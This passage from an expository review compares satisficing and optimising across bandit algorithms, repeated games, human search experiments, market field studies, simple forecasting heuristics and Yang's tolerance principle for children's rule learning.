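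As in the search for a flat, the satisficer has less to rule out. If her target is 65 per cent, the commuter on the second bus only has to compare its average with that known number, and the longer she rides it, the less likely the average is to fall below 65. An optimiser has no such number, so she has to keep checking whether the first bus is better than it has seemed.

A fixed ceiling can still be high. For the two buses and a target of 65 per cent, the formula of Michel and colleagues gives a ceiling of about 80. Someone who took the worse bus every day would need 1,600 mornings to fall that far short of the target, so the guarantee is no use before then.

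The target also gives the learner information. If it lies between the best and second-best averages, only the best option satisfies her, so a ceiling on satisficing regret implies a ceiling on ordinary regret. The satisficer therefore eventually has lower ordinary regret than any optimiser who lacks this information. But somebody has to know where to set the target. If no option's average reaches it, satisficing regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds whatever the learner does. Michel and colleagues designed a second algorithm for this case. It switches to UCB1 when no option seems able to reach the target, which keeps ordinary regret logarithmic.

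All of these algorithms keep responding to results. A learner who tested the options for a while and then permanently committed to one would have a small chance of having chosen badly, in which case her losses would grow forever.

With thousands of options, or a continuous range of them, testing and discarding the bad ones one by one takes too many trials. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) instead uses an optimising algorithm to find candidates. The method runs the optimiser for a while, picks one of its choices at random and tries that option many times. It then stays with the option as long as a cautious estimate of its average remains above the target, and otherwise starts again with a longer run. Expected satisficing regret again stays below a fixed limit, which depends on how far the best option exceeds the target. Feng and colleagues also built a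 version that keeps such a limit while making very large losses extremely unlikely. Optimisers can't do both, because any algorithm with logarithmic ordinary regret has a larger risk of an occasional disastrous run.

Later papers extend the ceiling to harder problems, provided the target is achievable. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) covers learners with limited resources. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) covers learners who choose combinations of options, such as radio beams and transmission rates for several users.

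The ceiling on satisficing regret generally disappears if the payoffs change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that a single change at an unknown time is enough to make the lowest achievable satisficing regret grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the learner knew when the changes happened, she could start afresh after each one, and her regret would depend only on the number of changes. The ceiling also survives if one option stays above the target throughout and no other option drops from above the target to below it.

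These results show how well a learner can meet a target, but they can't show that having a target is better than looking for the best option, because satisficing regret doesn't count missed improvements above the target as a loss. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses ordinary regret even for satisficing algorithms, to compare them with optimisers on the same measure.

### When there are too many options to try

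Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, found a large advantage for satisficing on a measure that counts missed improvements. In their simplest example, each of K options always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After t tries, no method has more than a t/K chance of having found the best option. But a learner who tries options in turn can expect to find one within 0.1 of the maximum in about ten tries, whether there are a thousand options or a million. Identifying the best of a million options takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first one within 0.1 of the best takes fewer than five.

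They also give early payoffs more weight by multiplying the payoff t rounds ahead by α^t, where α is slightly below 1. With unlimited options, Thompson sampling never repeats a choice, because something better always remains untried. At α = 0.99, its discounted regret is 50, compared with at most 10 for a satisficing version that settles for the first option above a suitable level. At α = 0.9999, the figures are 5,000 and at most 100.

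The losing algorithm in this example aims to find the best option. An optimiser who maximised the discounted total would also settle early, for the same reasons as in optimal stopping. The satisficer could also set her aspiration level easily because she knew that payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The example is therefore evidence against searching for the best option when time is short, but not against optimisation in general.

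### Learners who affect each other

In all these problems, the reward from an option does not depend on what other people choose. When it does, satisficers and optimisers can reach very different outcomes. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate, which loses her 2 points and gives the other player 3, or defect, which changes neither player's score. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Whatever the other player does, a player scores 2 points more by defecting, so two players who choose their best responses both defect.

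Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues (1996), in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, studied two satisficers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player's last payoff fell below her aspiration level, she changes her action with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Otherwise she repeats it. In the published paper, Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let aspirations follow payoffs and occasionally shift at random. They proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the shifts are rare enough, the players eventually cooperate most of the time.

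Suppose both players are defecting and aspire to half a point each. Each gets 0, which satisfies neither, so each occasionally switches to cooperating. If only one switches, she gets −2 and soon switches back. If both switch in the same round, each gets 1 and keeps cooperating. Either could then get 3 by defecting, but a satisfied player does not experiment. Slow adjustment of aspirations matters because if they dropped quickly to 0, both players would be content with mutual defection.

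In this model, the same two players meet repeatedly. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) instead modelled a large population that forms new pairs every period and shares one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the average payoff. If dissatisfied players switch readily enough, a constant share of the population cooperates in the long run, but always less than half.

Cooperation is also possible without evolving aspirations. *Games With Tolerant Players* (Ghosh and Halpern, 2017) models a player who accepts any action whose payoff is within some tolerance of her best response's payoff. She then accepts cooperation exactly when her tolerance is at least the payoff she loses by cooperating, which is 2 points here whatever the other player does.

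Game theorists usually predict behaviour with a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) relax this so that each player takes one of her top k actions given the others' actions, where k can differ between players. If k is 1 for everyone, this is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Only about 63 per cent of games have one. But if a single player may take her second-best action, an equilibrium exists in all but a tiny share of games, and that share shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

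In another learning process, players reconsider at random times and choose one of their top k responses to what the others are currently doing, with k at least 2 for everyone. Players keep their current action if nothing has changed since they last moved. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that if there are many players with a limited number of actions each, this process ends in a satisficing equilibrium in almost all possible games, though these may not resemble the games people actually play.

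Their example is a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets what she asks for, plus 20 more if she asked for exactly one less than the other. The game has no Nash equilibrium without randomising, because one player can always gain by changing her request. If each player may take her second-best action, then in equilibrium either both ask for 20, or one asks for 19 and the other for 20. In an earlier experiment by Arad and Rubinstein, people did tend to ask for high amounts.

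A top-k player is a satisficer only in the loose sense, since she need not have an aspiration level. Pradelski and Tarbush point out that she may have overlooked a few actions and picked the best of the rest.

### When the two end in the same place

A satisficer and an optimiser eventually make nearly the same choices if there are few options, the payoffs are fixed and do not depend on other learners, and the satisficer's aspiration level is suitable. A suitable level can be fixed between the best and second-best average payoffs, or it can move as Gilboa and Schmeidler's second theorem requires. An observer can then learn little from the two learners' later choices about which one is the satisficer, but may learn more from how much evidence each needed before settling on those choices.

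With a target of 50 per cent, the commuter needs about 96 mornings on the first bus before she can expect its average to be two standard errors (the typical distance between an average and the true rate) above the target. An optimiser needs about 180 mornings on each bus to separate the two equally clearly. The satisficer's advantage depends on the margin between the first bus's true rate and the target. With a target of 59 per cent, she would need about 9,600 mornings to be as sure about the first bus.

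Adding options gives an optimiser more to test, but makes no difference to a satisficer who has already found one that is good enough. An experimenter could also secretly improve an option that the learner has stopped using. An optimiser who is still exploring can discover the improvement, but a satisfied learner with a fixed aspiration level cannot. Gilboa and Schmeidler's learner could also discover it, because resets of her aspiration level make her dissatisfied from time to time, so returning to an abandoned option does not by itself prove that a learner is optimising.

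## Experiments and field studies of people deciding alone

People's final choices alone cannot show whether they satisficed, so researchers also record their searches. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions that can be tested with data on which options a person looked at and in what order. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she looked at all of them, and the value of the best option she has seen so far should predict whether she keeps looking. Both predictions also hold for an optimiser in the standard stopping problem, so an experimenter must also vary the cost of looking or the number of options to separate the two accounts.

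### Choosing among sums

Caplin and colleagues designed a task in which anyone who did the arithmetic could identify the best option. Each option was a dollar amount, written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Each round offered 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each. The 22 participants, students at New York University, could take as long as they liked and were paid the value of their choices in two randomly selected rounds. They missed the best option in 38 per cent of 657 rounds, which cost them 17 per cent of the maximum on average. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it in 65 per cent of rounds.

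To find out why, the researchers gave the same problems to 76 students under a different payment scheme. A student could select any option at any time and change her selection as often as she liked. The computer paid her for whatever she had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave her a reason to keep the best sum she had found so far selected, so her sequence of selections showed how her search progressed.

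If students worked out one sum at a time, they should have switched only to larger sums. For almost 70 per cent of them, more than nine in ten switches were to larger sums. The researchers then estimated a stopping level for each combination of set size and difficulty. Students mostly continued when their current sum was below the level and stopped when it was above. The levels correctly classified about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue for the simple sums and 78 per cent for the hard ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

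Students who found a large sum first stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer, which suggests that they had not given themselves a fixed amount of time. If they had looked at every option and made errors large enough to explain their choices, they would have switched to smaller sums more often than they did. Even with such errors, simulated students missed the best of 40 hard options in only 44 per cent of rounds, whereas the real students missed it in 81 per cent.

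With ten options, the students' level fell from $9.54 for simple sums to $6.36 for harder ones, as an optimiser's should, because each look took more effort. But for simple sums their level also rose from $9.54 with ten options to $15.54 with forty, whereas an optimiser's level should not depend on the number of options. An optimiser would also have lowered her level as the two minutes passed, because later selections were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found little evidence that students did so. They suggest that students were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people don't know what is available and a longer list is a reason to search more.

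These two departures are the experiment's best evidence for satisficing over optimising, because they come from cases where the two accounts' predictions differ. However, the estimates assume that everyone in a condition had the same level, apart from random variation. A few students also followed the estimated levels less than half the time.

### Snacks, web pages and noodles

Under much greater time pressure, people show no sharp stopping level. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) asked 41 hungry students to rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then had three seconds to make each of 75 choices from sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, while a camera recorded where they looked. Afterwards, they could eat their choice from one randomly selected round.

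If a student satisficed, her probability of stopping should jump from about 0 to 100 per cent once a snack reached some rating. Instead, it rose gradually with the rating and never exceeded 50 per cent, even in the first two seconds, before time was short. An optimiser who loses nothing by looking should continue until she runs out of snacks or time, then take the best she has seen. Her probability of stopping should therefore jump after a certain number of looks, but the students' probability rose gradually with the number of looks too. The best-fitting model was a hybrid in which the chance of stopping grows with both the value of the best snack so far and the time elapsed.

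Averaging over students would also produce a gradual curve if each student had a sharp level but those levels differed. Such differences can't easily explain why students so often looked past the snacks they had rated highest, which should have met almost anyone's level. But each look took only about a third of a second, so students had little to gain by stopping early. Satisficing saves more effort when each option takes work to evaluate, as in the arithmetic task.

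An aspiration level that changes during the search may describe quick searches better than a fixed one. Lu and Hutchinson (2017) tracked people's eyes during an online shopping experiment and compared three accounts of when they clicked on a link. The threshold for clicking could be fixed, could depend at each moment on the potential gain from one more look, as in the mathematics of optimal stopping, or could change over the search according to a rough rule. The third account fitted best, which counts against both a fixed aspiration level and the optimal-stopping calculation.

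In the experiments with sums and snacks, each option had a single value. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, tested Simon's proposal that people set a separate acceptable level for each attribute. They tracked the eye movements of people choosing among familiar brands of instant noodles. In their satisficing model, a packet has to be acceptable on every attribute, so a low price cannot make up for an unacceptable flavour. They compared it with a multinomial logit model, in which the attributes add up to a total score and people are more likely to choose packets with higher scores. The satisficing model better predicted choices that the researchers had held back. But it also took account of the order in which people looked at the packets, which the standard logit model ignores, so the stopping rule may not explain all of the improvement. Artinger and colleagues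 add that people who had found an acceptable packet gathered more information to check it before they stopped.

Eye movements have also supported optimising models. Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015) modelled them as the choices of someone who looks ahead and weighs the effort of getting more information against the benefit of a better decision, and found that this improved predictions. Such models can be hard to classify as either optimising or satisficing. Gabaix and colleagues (2006) gave people eight options with nine attributes each, a problem too complex to solve optimally. People behaved as if they repeatedly compared stopping now with stopping after one more piece of information. Artinger and colleagues classify this shortcut as a satisficing heuristic, although every step in it weighs effort against expected gains.

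### Car dealers and taxi drivers

Used-car dealers are in much the same position as Simon's house seller, with the asking price as the aspiration level and customers as the options. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed online offers of two BMW models by 628 German dealers for 15 months from December 2010. They compared cars whose advertisements matched on 27 attributes. The average dealer's starting price was nearly halfway between the prices of the cheapest and most expensive matching cars. Prices changed at 511 of the dealers, after 33 days on average and by about 3 per cent, and 97 per cent of the changes were reductions. The most common strategy was to hold the price for a fixed period, lower it, and repeat until the car sold.

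This strategy can produce what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer offers two matching cars at different prices on the same day. They found such a twin for 14 per cent of cars. The strategy creates this difference whenever one twin has been on the lot longer and has already had its price cut. An optimiser would have little reason to price the twins differently if buyers valued them equally. However, some twins may not have been quite identical, because the researchers rounded mileages to 10,000 kilometres.

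Prices across the market fitted an equilibrium model by the economist Hal Varian, in which sellers pick their prices at random from a calculated range. But sellers who did that would raise prices about as often as they lowered them, and the dealers did not. The model's poor description of individual dealers, despite its fit to market prices, illustrates Simon's objection to judging a theory of behaviour by its results alone.

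Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97 per cent of dealers used an aspiration level. That figure must include most of the 117 dealers who never changed a price. A constant price is weak evidence for an aspiration level, since every seller has to set a price. Falling prices aren't decisive either, because Simon's optimal house seller also lowered his price over time. Dealers held prices for shorter periods in areas with more people and more competitors. Satisficing and optimisation can both explain this, because a dealer there learns sooner that a price is too high.

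In 1997, Camerer and colleagues suggested that New York taxi drivers stop work once they reach a daily income target, which would mean working less on the days when driving pays best. Jacobs (2021), in *On the Significance of Information*, describes how Farber later challenged this with five years of New York records, in which most drivers worked longer when earnings were higher.

Jacobs then studied more than 11 million trips by 3,500 drivers in Hamburg with Artinger and Gigerenzer. Even machine-learning methods could barely predict a driver's hourly earnings. The researchers tested how well two models of utility maximisation and four satisficing rules predicted when drivers would end their shifts. Utility maximisation gave the best predictions for fewer than 1 per cent of drivers. For the great majority, the best predictor was a rule to stop after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount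 of income.

The hours rule is weaker evidence against optimisation than this result suggests. A driver who can't predict which hours will be good and gets steadily more tired may do best by working about the same number of hours every day. Having to hand over the taxi to a colleague at six would produce a similar pattern. An income target is harder to reconcile with optimising, because the driver then decides when to stop based on what she has already earned, even if that doesn't help her predict the next hour.

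### Practice and the value of deciding quickly

People come closer to the optimum when they face the same kind of search repeatedly. Artinger and colleagues cite several studies, published between 2017 and 2020, in which people who could learn from experience approximated an optimal stopping rule. In one, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had people play a version of the secretary problem many times with values from the same distribution. After a few games, the players' thresholds were close to optimal. But the students who chose among sums did not improve from round to round. Caplin and colleagues think this may be because they had shown the students the distribution of values at the start, which left little to learn.

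The practice studies are good evidence that learning can lead people to nearly optimal behaviour. But a satisficer whose aspiration level changes with experience may also reach the best threshold, so the studies don't show that anyone calculated it. Both kinds of learner need many similar problems and quick feedback, which people get in a laboratory game but rarely when they look for a flat.

Edward Vul and three colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that stopping after very little evidence can be optimal, a view close in spirit to resource-rational analysis. They considered a person who makes many decisions by sampling from her beliefs, for example by recalling cases. Each sample takes time that she could spend on the next decision.

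Suppose she repeatedly chooses between two answers. Each sample favours an answer with a probability equal to the chance that the answer is right, and she goes with the majority. If that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she will be right 67 per cent of the time with one sample, 70 per cent with three, and never more than 75 per cent however many she draws. If she earns a point for each right answer, one sample earns her more points per hour than any larger number, unless acting on a decision takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample. With one sample, she picks each answer as often as it is likely to be right (probability matching) instead of always picking the likelier one, which seems careless on any single question.

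The result depends on the penalty for mistakes. If this person lost a point for each wrong answer, a single sample would be best only when acting took less than nine times as long as sampling. But the argument shows that deciding on little evidence is not in itself a sign of satisficing, since she has no aspiration level and stops after one sample, whatever that sample is.

### Contests between simple rules and statistical models

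Satisficing could also be a good way to make predictions when data are scarce. Artinger and colleagues review contests between simple rules and statistical models to predict new cases. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the attribute that has been the most reliable guide, and uses the next attribute only if the options tie. Multiple regression weights and adds up all the attributes. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 datasets, on topics from school dropout rates to property prices. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones.

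Marketing managers often use a rule called the hiatus heuristic, which predicts that a customer will buy again only if her last purchase was recent enough. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a more sophisticated model was better, but the heuristic did as well or better in all three industries they studied. In 2018, Artinger and co-authors tested the heuristic on 60 datasets from many fields. The heuristic outperformed logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

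Artinger and Gigerenzer explain such results by dividing the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same model to many samples, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise in the data adds error that no model can remove. A model with many parameters can have low bias, but in a small sample it also fits accidental patterns, which raises its variance. A rule with a single threshold may be somewhat wrong on average, but its predictions change less between samples. With enough reliable data, the complex model's variance shrinks and it can predict better than the simple rule.

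The threshold in a simple rule may come from optimisation. For the Bank of England, Aikman and colleagues built a short decision tree that classifies a bank as vulnerable if, for instance, its leverage ratio is below 4.1 per cent. A version with statistically estimated parameters predicted vulnerable banks better than a logit model. In the best version, experts chose the attributes and the order in which to check them, and a statistical method set the thresholds.

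Some of the evidence for simple forecasting rules has weakened since it was published. Artinger and colleagues cite the historian Allan Lichtman's checklist of 13 yes-or-no questions, which they say had predicted every American presidential election since 1984. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. Statistical methods for small datasets have also improved. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets, outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. The contests described here did not include TabPFN, so they show only that simple rules could match or beat the statistical methods of their time.

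### From records to procedures

A prediction contest compares outcomes, so a rule can win even if nobody has ever used it. Evidence of how people decide has to come from their behaviour, and each way of recording it leaves something out. Prices and shift times do not reveal a dealer's or driver's reasons, so Artinger and Gigerenzer also interviewed 55 dealers. Eye tracking shows the order of search, but a second look at a snack may mean that the student is about to choose it or is trying to find one she remembers. Provisional selections show when someone found a better option, but miss any sums they worked out and rejected. None of these records shows directly how people decide what is good enough. Caplin and colleagues could draw some conclusions about this only because they also varied the number of options, the difficulty of the sums and the rules for payment.

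## Rule learning in children and the tolerance principle

Researchers who study satisficing usually have to estimate from people's behaviour what those people count as good enough. The linguist Charles Yang proposes a formula that gives this threshold in advance for children learning the rules of a language. An English-speaking child has to learn that she can add "-ed" to almost any verb, despite "went", "held" and more than a hundred other irregular forms, and that the pattern in "sing" and "sang" does not extend to "bring". Children seem to distinguish sharply between the two patterns. Yang (2023), in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, cites a study of 20,000 past-tense forms in which children added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as in "holded", 8 to 10 per cent of the time, but wrongly extended an irregular pattern only 0.2 per cent of the time.

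Yang (2016), in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, explains this with the tolerance principle. Suppose that a rule could apply to N of the words a child knows, and that e of them are exceptions. She adopts the rule and extends it to new words only if:

e ≤ N / ln N

Under the tolerance principle, a child accepts a rule for N words if it has no more than N / ln N exceptions, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If there are more exceptions, she memorises each word's form separately. N and the number of exceptions both count distinct words, regardless of how often she hears each one. With 16 words, ln N is about 2.77 and the limit is 5.77, so she accepts a rule with five exceptions and rejects one with six.

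### How search time sets the limit

Yang assumes that a speaker looks for a verb's past tense by searching a list in her memory one word at a time, starting with the most frequent. Reaching the word in place i takes i steps. Without a rule, the list contains all N words. With a rule, it contains only the e exceptions, but she must check them all before applying the rule, so each regular word takes e steps.

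Her average time also depends on how often she needs each word. Yang uses Zipf's law, a rough regularity in large samples of language, by which the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, the word in place i accounts for a share 1/(i × H(N)) of all uses. Multiplying this share by i steps gives 1/H(N) for every word, because rarer words take longer to reach but come up less often. Adding up all N words gives the average time without a rule:

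T(N, N) = N / H(N)

For the time with a rule, Yang treats the exceptions as a share e/N of all uses. By the same reasoning, finding one of them takes e/H(e) steps on average. All other uses take e steps:

T(N, e) = (e/N) × e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) × e

The child adopts the rule if she needs fewer steps on average with it than without it, where T(N, N) is the average without it. With 16 words, she needs 4.73 steps without a rule. With a rule, she needs 4.12 steps if there are five exceptions, 4.67 if there are six and 5.12 if there are seven. On this calculation she adopts the rule with up to six exceptions, one more than the formula allows.

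The difference comes from two approximations. Yang first replaces H(N) with ln N. He then finds that the two times are nearly equal when e/N is 1/ln N, with an error that shrinks as N grows. This is because when exceptions are a small share of the words, almost every use takes e steps, so T(N, e) is close to e and the rule saves time when e is below N / ln N. For 16 words, the first approximation alone would raise the limit from six exceptions to seven, and the second lowers it to five. In *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, Yang writes that the logarithm is a good substitute only when N is fairly large, but is accurate in practice "for reasons not understood".

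The tolerated share of exceptions is 1/ln N, which falls as N grows. A child can accept 4 exceptions among 10 words (40 per cent), 21 among 100 (21 per cent) and 144 among 1,000 (14 per cent). In about five million words of speech to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147, so "-ed" qualifies as a rule. Of the eight verbs ending in "-ing", only three change to "-ang". The other five exceed the limit of 3.8 exceptions, so this change does not qualify.

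The share of exceptions a rule can tolerate falls as a child learns more words, so a child can adopt a rule and later have to give it up. Yang's example is the pattern in "give her a book". Of the 40 most frequent verbs with a suitable meaning, 10 do not allow the pattern, which is just under the limit of 10.8. A child who knew only these verbs would use the pattern freely, which could explain errors such as "I said them no". Of the 50 most frequent, 16 do not allow it, which is over the limit of 12.8. As the child learns more verbs, she should therefore go back to memorising which ones allow the pattern.

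### A good-enough rule chosen for speed

In his 2023 article, Yang describes the principle in satisficing terms, writing that learners can generalise a rule with exceptions if it is "good enough" to account for most of the words concerned. The limit on exceptions then works as an aspiration level, and a child whose rule meets it doesn't need to find one with fewer exceptions.

But the level itself comes from an optimising argument. In the 2016 book, Yang conjectures that people organise rules and exceptions to minimise the time it takes to use language. The child compares two ways of organising her vocabulary and chooses the faster. Braginsky's *Evaluating models of productivity in language acquisition* accordingly describes the principle as a model of a learner who optimises for computational efficiency.

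Yang does not think that children calculate logarithms. He suggests that the two ways of organising words may compete in the child's mind, and that the faster one wins. If so, the limit on exceptions should change with anything that affects search times, such as how often the exceptions occur. But a child might instead compare the number of exceptions with a fixed limit. She would then be satisficing, using a limit that saves time in a typical vocabulary but perhaps not in hers. The two accounts make different predictions when word frequencies do not follow Zipf's law, or when the exceptions are unusually common or rare.

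### Tests with infants, children and adults

In *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, Shi and Emond (2023) tested the limit for 16 items on 48 babies aged 14 months. The babies played for about seven minutes while hearing three-word sentences in Russian, which none of them was learning. For some babies, the rule swapped the first two words of a sentence, and for others it swapped the last two. They heard each regular sentence in its basic order and then with the words swapped, but heard each exception only in its basic order. Half the babies heard 11 regular sentences and 5 exceptions, and the other half heard 10 and 6.

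The researchers then played new sentences and measured how long each baby looked at a screen. In their earlier experiments, babies who had learned a rule looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar swap. The babies who had heard five exceptions looked 2.3 seconds longer on average, which suggests they had learned the rule. Those who had heard six looked only 0.54 seconds longer, which could easily be chance.

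Regular sentences were in the majority in both groups, so the result counts against the idea that a simple majority is enough. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. Shi and Emond estimated that better learning in the five-exception group would make the data only about twice as probable as no difference would. They also combined the data from these babies with data from earlier experiments, in which babies had heard 100, 80 or 50 per cent regular sentences. A single step between 62.5 and 68.75 per cent fitted the looking times better than a straight line, but it explained only about 7 per cent of the variation, compared with 3 per cent for the line.

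*Testing the Tolerance Principle* (Schuler, Yang and Newport, 2016) reports an experiment with older children in which the contrast was much clearer. Fifteen children aged five to eight learned nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with "ka", and each of the others had its own marker. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions. Seven children learned a language with five regular nouns and four exceptions, and eight learned one with three regular nouns and six exceptions. The researchers then asked the children for the plurals of new nouns.

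When the language had four exceptions, the children used "ka" for 92 per cent of the new nouns, and six of the seven used it every time. When it had six exceptions, they used "ka" for only 17 per cent, and most often added no marker. Twenty adults used it for 65 per cent of the new nouns with four exceptions and 52 per cent with six. These figures are close to the 75 and 58 per cent of plural sentences in which they had heard "ka", so the adults seem to have been probability matching. Schuler and colleagues suggest that adults may do this only when there are few words to keep track of.

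Any limit of at least four and below six exceptions would fit this experiment, and so would a simple majority. The two experiments are more informative together, because no fixed percentage explains both results. The children generalised when 56 per cent of nouns were regular, but the babies did not when 62.5 per cent of sentences were. Both results fit a tolerated share of exceptions that falls as the number of items grows. However, this is only suggestive, because the participants differed by several years in age and did different tasks.

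The experiment with nouns also shows that "optimising" can mean different things. Even with six exceptions, "ka" was the most likely marker for a new noun, because three nouns took it and no other marker had more than one. A learner maximising the chance of being right would therefore have said "ka" every time in both languages, but neither the children nor the adults did. If the children were optimising, they were optimising something else, such as the search time in Yang's derivation.

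### Counting words or saving time

Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, compared Yang's formula with an exact solution of the inequality behind it. The exact limits are somewhat higher: 4.5 exceptions instead of 4.3 for 10 words, 23.2 instead of 21.7 for 100, and 152.8 instead of 144.8 for 1,000. These differences rarely matter in practice, but one affects Shi and Emond's experiment. The exact calculation allows six exceptions among 16 items, so it predicts that both groups of babies should have learned the rule. This alone is a weak objection, because a rule with six exceptions would reduce search time by only about 1 per cent.

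Ma and colleagues also found that the result depends on which words are irregular. Take ten words in Zipfian proportions, of which seven are exceptions. Without a rule, the average search takes 3.42 steps. With a rule, it takes 3.20 if the three regular words are the rarest, but 3.78 if they are the second, fifth and sixth most frequent. So a rule can save time even though the exceptions far exceed the limit of four. (Ma and colleagues' tables show the opposite pattern, because they reduce the weight of the exceptions twice. The figures here weight each word once, by its frequency.)

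This happens because frequent regular words would be near the top of a complete list, where a speaker finds them quickly, while a rule makes her check all the exceptions first. If the regular words are the rarest, a rule always saves time, even if only one word follows it. Yang argued that the limit hardly changes when the exceptions are concentrated among the more frequent words, but in this small example it changes enough to change whether the rule or the list is faster.

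Shi and Emond's babies heard every item equally often, rather than with the uneven frequencies described by Zipf's law. With 16 equally frequent items, a search takes 8.5 steps on average without a rule and 5.1 with a rule and six exceptions. A baby minimising her search time for the sentences she had heard should therefore have adopted the rule easily, but the babies apparently did not.

In the experiment by Schuler and colleagues, the regular nouns were the most frequent. If the nouns had followed Zipf's law exactly, a rule with four exceptions would have made the search slower, at 3.7 steps instead of 3.2 without it. The actual frequencies were more even, so the two times were close and the rule still had no clear advantage, but nearly all the children adopted it.

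Both results fit the formula better than they fit the argument behind it, because one would expect them from learners who count different items and apply a limit, regardless of how much time the rule saves. Yang could reply that evolution or development did the optimising, preparing learners for the word frequencies of ordinary language rather than those of a laboratory. In his book, he acknowledges that the frequencies learners seem to use are strikingly detached from the real ones, and he leaves the reason open.

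How often words are repeated affects how adults generalise. In *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, Jarosz and colleagues (2025) taught people invented languages in three experiments, varying both the number of words that followed a pattern and how often those words came up. Increasing either made people learn the pattern faster and extend it more. The effect of repetition contradicts the tolerance principle's formula, which does not include repetition. It is also hard to explain by search time, because making regular words more frequent should reduce the advantage of a rule. Two computer models that learn gradually from each example reproduced the general trends.

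*Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* reports another case in which learners did not behave as the tolerance principle predicts. One group learned eight words, four with each of two endings, so each ending had four exceptions and neither should have become a rule. The other group learned twelve words, eight with one ending and four with the other, so only the more common ending should have become a rule.

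These findings make it less likely that the tolerance principle describes learning at every age. But they don't necessarily count against it as a principle that applies only to children, and the adults in the experiment by Schuler and colleagues did not follow it either.

### Counting the words that real children know

In everyday speech, a child's first error like "feeled" is good evidence that she has learned the rule for "-ed". By then, the number of irregular verbs she knows should be below the tolerance principle's limit. Ma and colleagues checked this in recordings of eight children by counting the verbs each had used up to and including the session with the first such error.

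Seven of the eight children had more irregular verbs than the tolerance principle allows. Adam, one of the most studied children in the field, had used 306 verbs, 62 of them irregular, and the limit for that many verbs is about 53. Only Peter met the prediction, with 67 irregular verbs out of 424 and a limit of about 70. The exact limits are slightly higher, but the same seven children exceed them.

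Yang had found the same problem for Adam and for another child, Eve, and attributed it to sampling. Recordings capture only a fraction of what a child can say, starting with the most common verbs. In speech to children, 54 of the 100 most frequent verbs are irregular, so a small sample will contain too large a share of irregular verbs. April's record, for example, included 50 verbs from just two sessions. Ma and colleagues accept that their samples may be too small, and add that a child may have learned the rule, or made her first error, before the session in which they first found an error.

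Sampling could therefore explain the failures, but if so, these records could not have confirmed the principle either. The supporting count of 1,022 verbs comes from speech addressed to many children, but the principle is about what one child knows. Yang also suspects that learners stop counting at a few hundred words, which would make N even smaller. A convincing test would need a nearly complete list of the verbs one child knows when she adopts the rule. Experiments with invented languages come closer to this because the researchers choose all the words.

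### Rules that few words follow

The linguist Hans-Olav Enger objected in 2022 that patterns with few members sometimes spread to much larger groups, which he thought the tolerance principle ruled out. In one Norwegian dialect, the ending "-de" for "the" seems to have started with a handful of nouns, such as the word for "head", and spread to a class that had more than 400 members in Old Norse.

In his reply, Yang says that Enger overlooked what a learner does when no rule passes. The learner divides the words into smaller groups, for example by their sound or grammatical gender, and looks for a rule within each. Suppose that 20 of 50 words follow one pattern, 20 follow a second and 10 follow a third. The limit for 50 words is 12.8 exceptions, so none of the patterns can be a general rule. But if the first two are good rules for words with particular features, the learner can set those words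 aside, and the third pattern can become the rule for everything else. Yang explains German plurals this way. The fewest nouns take the ending "-s", yet Germans use it for new words such as "iPhones".

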